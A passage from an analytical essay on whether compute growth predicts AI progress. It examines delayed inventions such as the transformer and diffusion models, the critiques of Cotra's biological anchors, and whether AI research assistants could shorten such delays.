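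Epoch AI acknowledges that this treatment reduces all progress in methods to one number and ignores how an improvement's value changes with scale. It defends effective compute by arguing that few other factors predict AI progress as well over the long run. That defence is reasonable for a model meant to cover decades of economic growth, but weaker if someone uses the model to predict the year in which a particular ability will arrive.

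### A method that arrives five years late

Suppose the compute for a new method becomes affordable in some year, and nobody finds the method for another five. Gundlach and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, put the growth of training compute for notable models at 4.1 times a year. Over five years that comes to

4.1^5 ≈ 1,200

so when the method finally appears, developers are using about 1,200 times as much compute as the forecaster expected them to be using.

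The error from the late method looks small beside the forecast's uncertainty. It is a factor of 1,200, or about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and the medians in the table alone span 13. The error equals 14% of the wider range and less than a quarter of the narrower one.

A five-year delay takes up more of the forecast range when compute grows faster, because faster growth brings the anchors closer together in time but does not obviously make people think of ideas sooner. Going from the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP to the evolution anchor's 10^41 takes 23 years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and 13 years if it grows 10.7 times. Five years is a fifth of the first span and two-fifths of the second. Alexander reports that current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to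 the 2040s, and five years is about a quarter of that range. For someone in 2026 who expects the arrival in 2030, a five-year delay more than doubles the wait.

A single delay still distorts a forecast less than a wrong growth rate does, because the delay shifts the forecast date once while the rate error compounds. Using Epoch AI's growth rates in Davidson's version moved the date by 13 years.

A late method also improves systems more abruptly, because users get all at once the gains that could have come gradually. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, replacing an LSTM with a transformer saves a factor of about 26 in compute at 10^18 FLOP. If researchers had kept using LSTMs through five more years of growth in training compute, they would have been training them with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, where the same curves give a factor of 190. This assumes that the curves hold far beyond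 the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

### Why the trend could be steady anyway

Forecasters can reasonably reply that the trend they use for improvements in methods already includes past delays. That trend has been fairly steady, possibly because compute has been growing.

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which both help more in larger training runs, accounted for most of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore kept growing as developers bought more chips. A researcher who measured efficiency against an LSTM each year would have recorded steady progress even in years when nobody discovered anything.

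Measured efficiency growth depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers with a mixture of experts, trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues count the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain.

Their reconstruction accounts for most of the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found for the same period. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better training text, smaller inventions or an error in the exponents. In their harshest sensitivity test, which changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter and kept the rest of the formula fixed, the total gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. That test exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the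 small-scale results, which they had measured.

If the explanation is right, forecasters can extend the trend in methods for the same reason they can extend the trend in compute. Fast-growing compute also limits how far a missing invention can set developers back. The transformer's 352-fold gain at a 2023 budget equals about four years of compute growth at 4.1 times a year, so missing the largest invention in language models would have delayed developers by roughly four years.

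This defence works only while compute keeps growing quickly. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.3 times a year, the same factor of 352 would equal 22 years of growth. Progress from better methods would slow as well. On the fitted curves, a transformer trained with C FLOP matches an LSTM trained with an amount proportional to C^1.39. If the compute used to train transformers grew 1.3 times a year, the compute an LSTM needed to match them would therefore grow 1.3^1.39 = 1.4 times a year. A forecaster who treated the two trends as independent would multiply 1.3 by Epoch AI's 3.0 for better methods and expect growth of 3.9 times a year. The true figure is probably between 1.4 and 3.9, since 1.4 leaves out every improvement other than the switch to transformers.

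Gundlach and colleagues list *GATE* and the scenario *AI 2027* among the forecasts that assume smooth gains from better methods whatever the level of compute. *GATE* does so because its software efficiency depends on research spending and not on the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from ten years of hardware progress. They also describe the history of AI methods as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design, which is hard to reconcile with smooth gains.

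### Whether good ideas can stay hidden

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives another reason to expect short delays. It argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. A new idea usually has to beat an older method that researchers have spent years tuning. A clumsy first attempt at the idea may lose at small scale, but it wins at large scale because the idea's advantage there is so great.

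Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and researchers could hardly overlook a factor of 100. Forethought concludes that people could not have kept the transformer undiscovered for long, and that policies that let training runs keep growing while holding back research on methods are therefore unlikely to work.

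Forethought's argument holds only for ideas that somebody tries. A bad transformer can beat a good LSTM only after someone has built the transformer, and translation researchers had both attention and enough compute for three years before anyone removed the recurrent network. Diffusion is harder for the argument to explain. The 2015 version was the sort of rough first attempt Forethought describes, and anyone could download the code, yet researchers put their growing compute into GANs. The argument doesn't cover residual connections, because they already helped in the small CIFAR-10 networks.

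The argument is more convincing about how long a delay can last than about whether one will occur. Once recurrence became expensive at Google's scale, several groups started looking for alternatives. But Forethought also points out that a scale-dependent idea worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if people find it later. A longer delay therefore makes the eventual change more abrupt.

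### When the missing piece is an idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked Cotra's method in 2021, calling forecasts from biology a trick that never works. Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and found two of Yudkowsky's arguments the most persuasive. One is that the brain's compute is the wrong guide to how much compute a machine needs. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable changes of approach, such as the move from hand-written logical rules to Deep Blue's search, rather than through gradual gains in efficiency. Since a new approach could at any time make AI much easier to build, Yudkowsky expected it sooner than Cotra did.

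In 2026 Alexander judged that no such change had come. He counted only two breaks in the trends, a rise in the size of training runs around 2010 and faster progress on long tasks around 2024, when developers began giving models more compute to work through each problem. He considered the second too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. He did accept Yudkowsky's argument that AI should come earlier than Cotra's date, because if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

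Six years is a short test when the delays in the university column were as long as nine and a half years. Cotra also had the advantage of writing after the transformer. A forecaster who applied her method in 2012, using the LSTM to represent the methods of the day, would not have foreseen the transformer, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky described. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it would have thrown the forecast off by about four years at 2023 budgets. An error of that size matters, but it doesn't make the method useless.

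In his 2025 essay series "Foom & Doom" and in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes predicted that a new kind of AI will replace large language models. It would not depend on training data for its abilities, and it would need "very little compute" to go from random parameters to human-level intelligence. He estimates that changes to the learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, have improved efficiency perhaps tenfold. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows, so large gains have to come from a different one.

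If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and partly because companies had already trained models with about 10^24 FLOP without producing transformative AI. Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. By the budget convention used for the four cases, a thousand of Nvidia's H100s running at a third of their peak speed would do 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. If a method as efficient as the brain exists, it is already feasible for a large laboratory, so its lag has begun.

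The four cases show that a whole field can spend years overlooking ideas that need little compute. That makes Byrnes's scenario hard to dismiss, but it doesn't make it likely. Each new method improved on systems that already worked to some degree, and the transformer's estimated advantage at the largest scales of 2017 was at most a factor of 77. Byrnes's scenario requires a much larger improvement, from a method nobody has demonstrated.

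Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, argued in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that research needs some compute, but it is far from obvious that it needs the largest amount anyone has. He said that AlexNet used two GPUs, and that no experiment for the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. He had an interest in making this argument, because he was explaining how his new company, Safe Superintelligence, could compete with richer rivals.

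Sutskever's examples match the hardware the inventors reported. But he picked the most famous breakthroughs, and in Barnett's less selective catalogue, about half of the innovations behind recent language models took more compute than eight H100s could supply in a month. Sutskever's remark is also of little use for estimating how much compute it takes to recognise a breakthrough. In 2017, eight GPUs were enough to show that the transformer translated well, but it took years of much larger runs to learn how capable it could become.

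### What is left of the three claims

Compute alone is not enough to predict when a particular method will appear. Forecasters can still name a year, as Cotra did, if they treat it as the middle of a wide range. A range of only three or four years either way is too narrow to allow for a delay as long as the one for residual connections.

Compute may still set the earliest possible date, but forecasters can rarely say what that date is. They would have to know how little compute a method nobody has invented could need. Cotra's anchors estimate what the methods of 2020 would need, and a better method could need far less. Epoch AI describes the date for training one giant model as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI, because that approach relies on brute force. A calculation meant to give the earliest date therefore gives something closer to a probable latest date, and even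 that assumes the methods of 2020 would work at sufficient scale.

The claim that compute sets the overall pace of progress holds up best. Between 2012 and 2023, language models improved roughly as fast as growing compute and a steady trend in methods would suggest. But forecasters can't assume that delays average out, because the transformer alone supplied most of the gain from better methods. Over twenty years, progress probably recovers from a delay to an invention of that size, since the late method brings its accumulated advantage with it. Most people who consult these forecasts, however, want to know about the next five years, when such a delay could still make the forecast wrong.

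### Would AI researchers shorten the delay?

Companies now use AI systems for part of their own research, which might shorten the time between affordable hardware and a working method. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

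Tireless assistants would have shortened some of the delays more than others. They could have saved years on diffusion models, where testing losses, noise levels and network settings was well-defined work that needed little hardware. They could also have saved years on AlphaFold 2, which needed more engineering than university groups could staff.

AI assistants would have helped less where researchers were not asking the right question. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities", and priorities explain much of the wait for the transformer, when nearly everyone assumed that sequence models needed recurrence. An assistant can also work efficiently toward the wrong goal. One told to raise the likelihood scores of diffusion models would have rejected the simplified loss, as the researchers of 2015 would have.

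AI systems could still help by trying many ideas that no person has time for. At a 2.5% yearly chance of independent discovery, the middle of the range from Clancy's evidence, an abandoned idea has an 88% chance of remaining undiscovered after five years. With ten times as many independent attempts, the chance falls to 28%. But copies of one model probably overlook the same ideas, so ten times as many agents would make fewer than ten times as many independent attempts.

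More attempts also need more chips. Ideas that help only in large models would have to wait for hardware whether people or programs proposed them, and compute for experiments would become scarcer as research labour became cheaper. AI researchers that could set their own priorities might therefore make forecasts based on compute more accurate, because methods would appear closer to the date when someone could afford the compute to find them. So far, the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI covers tasks that people have already defined.
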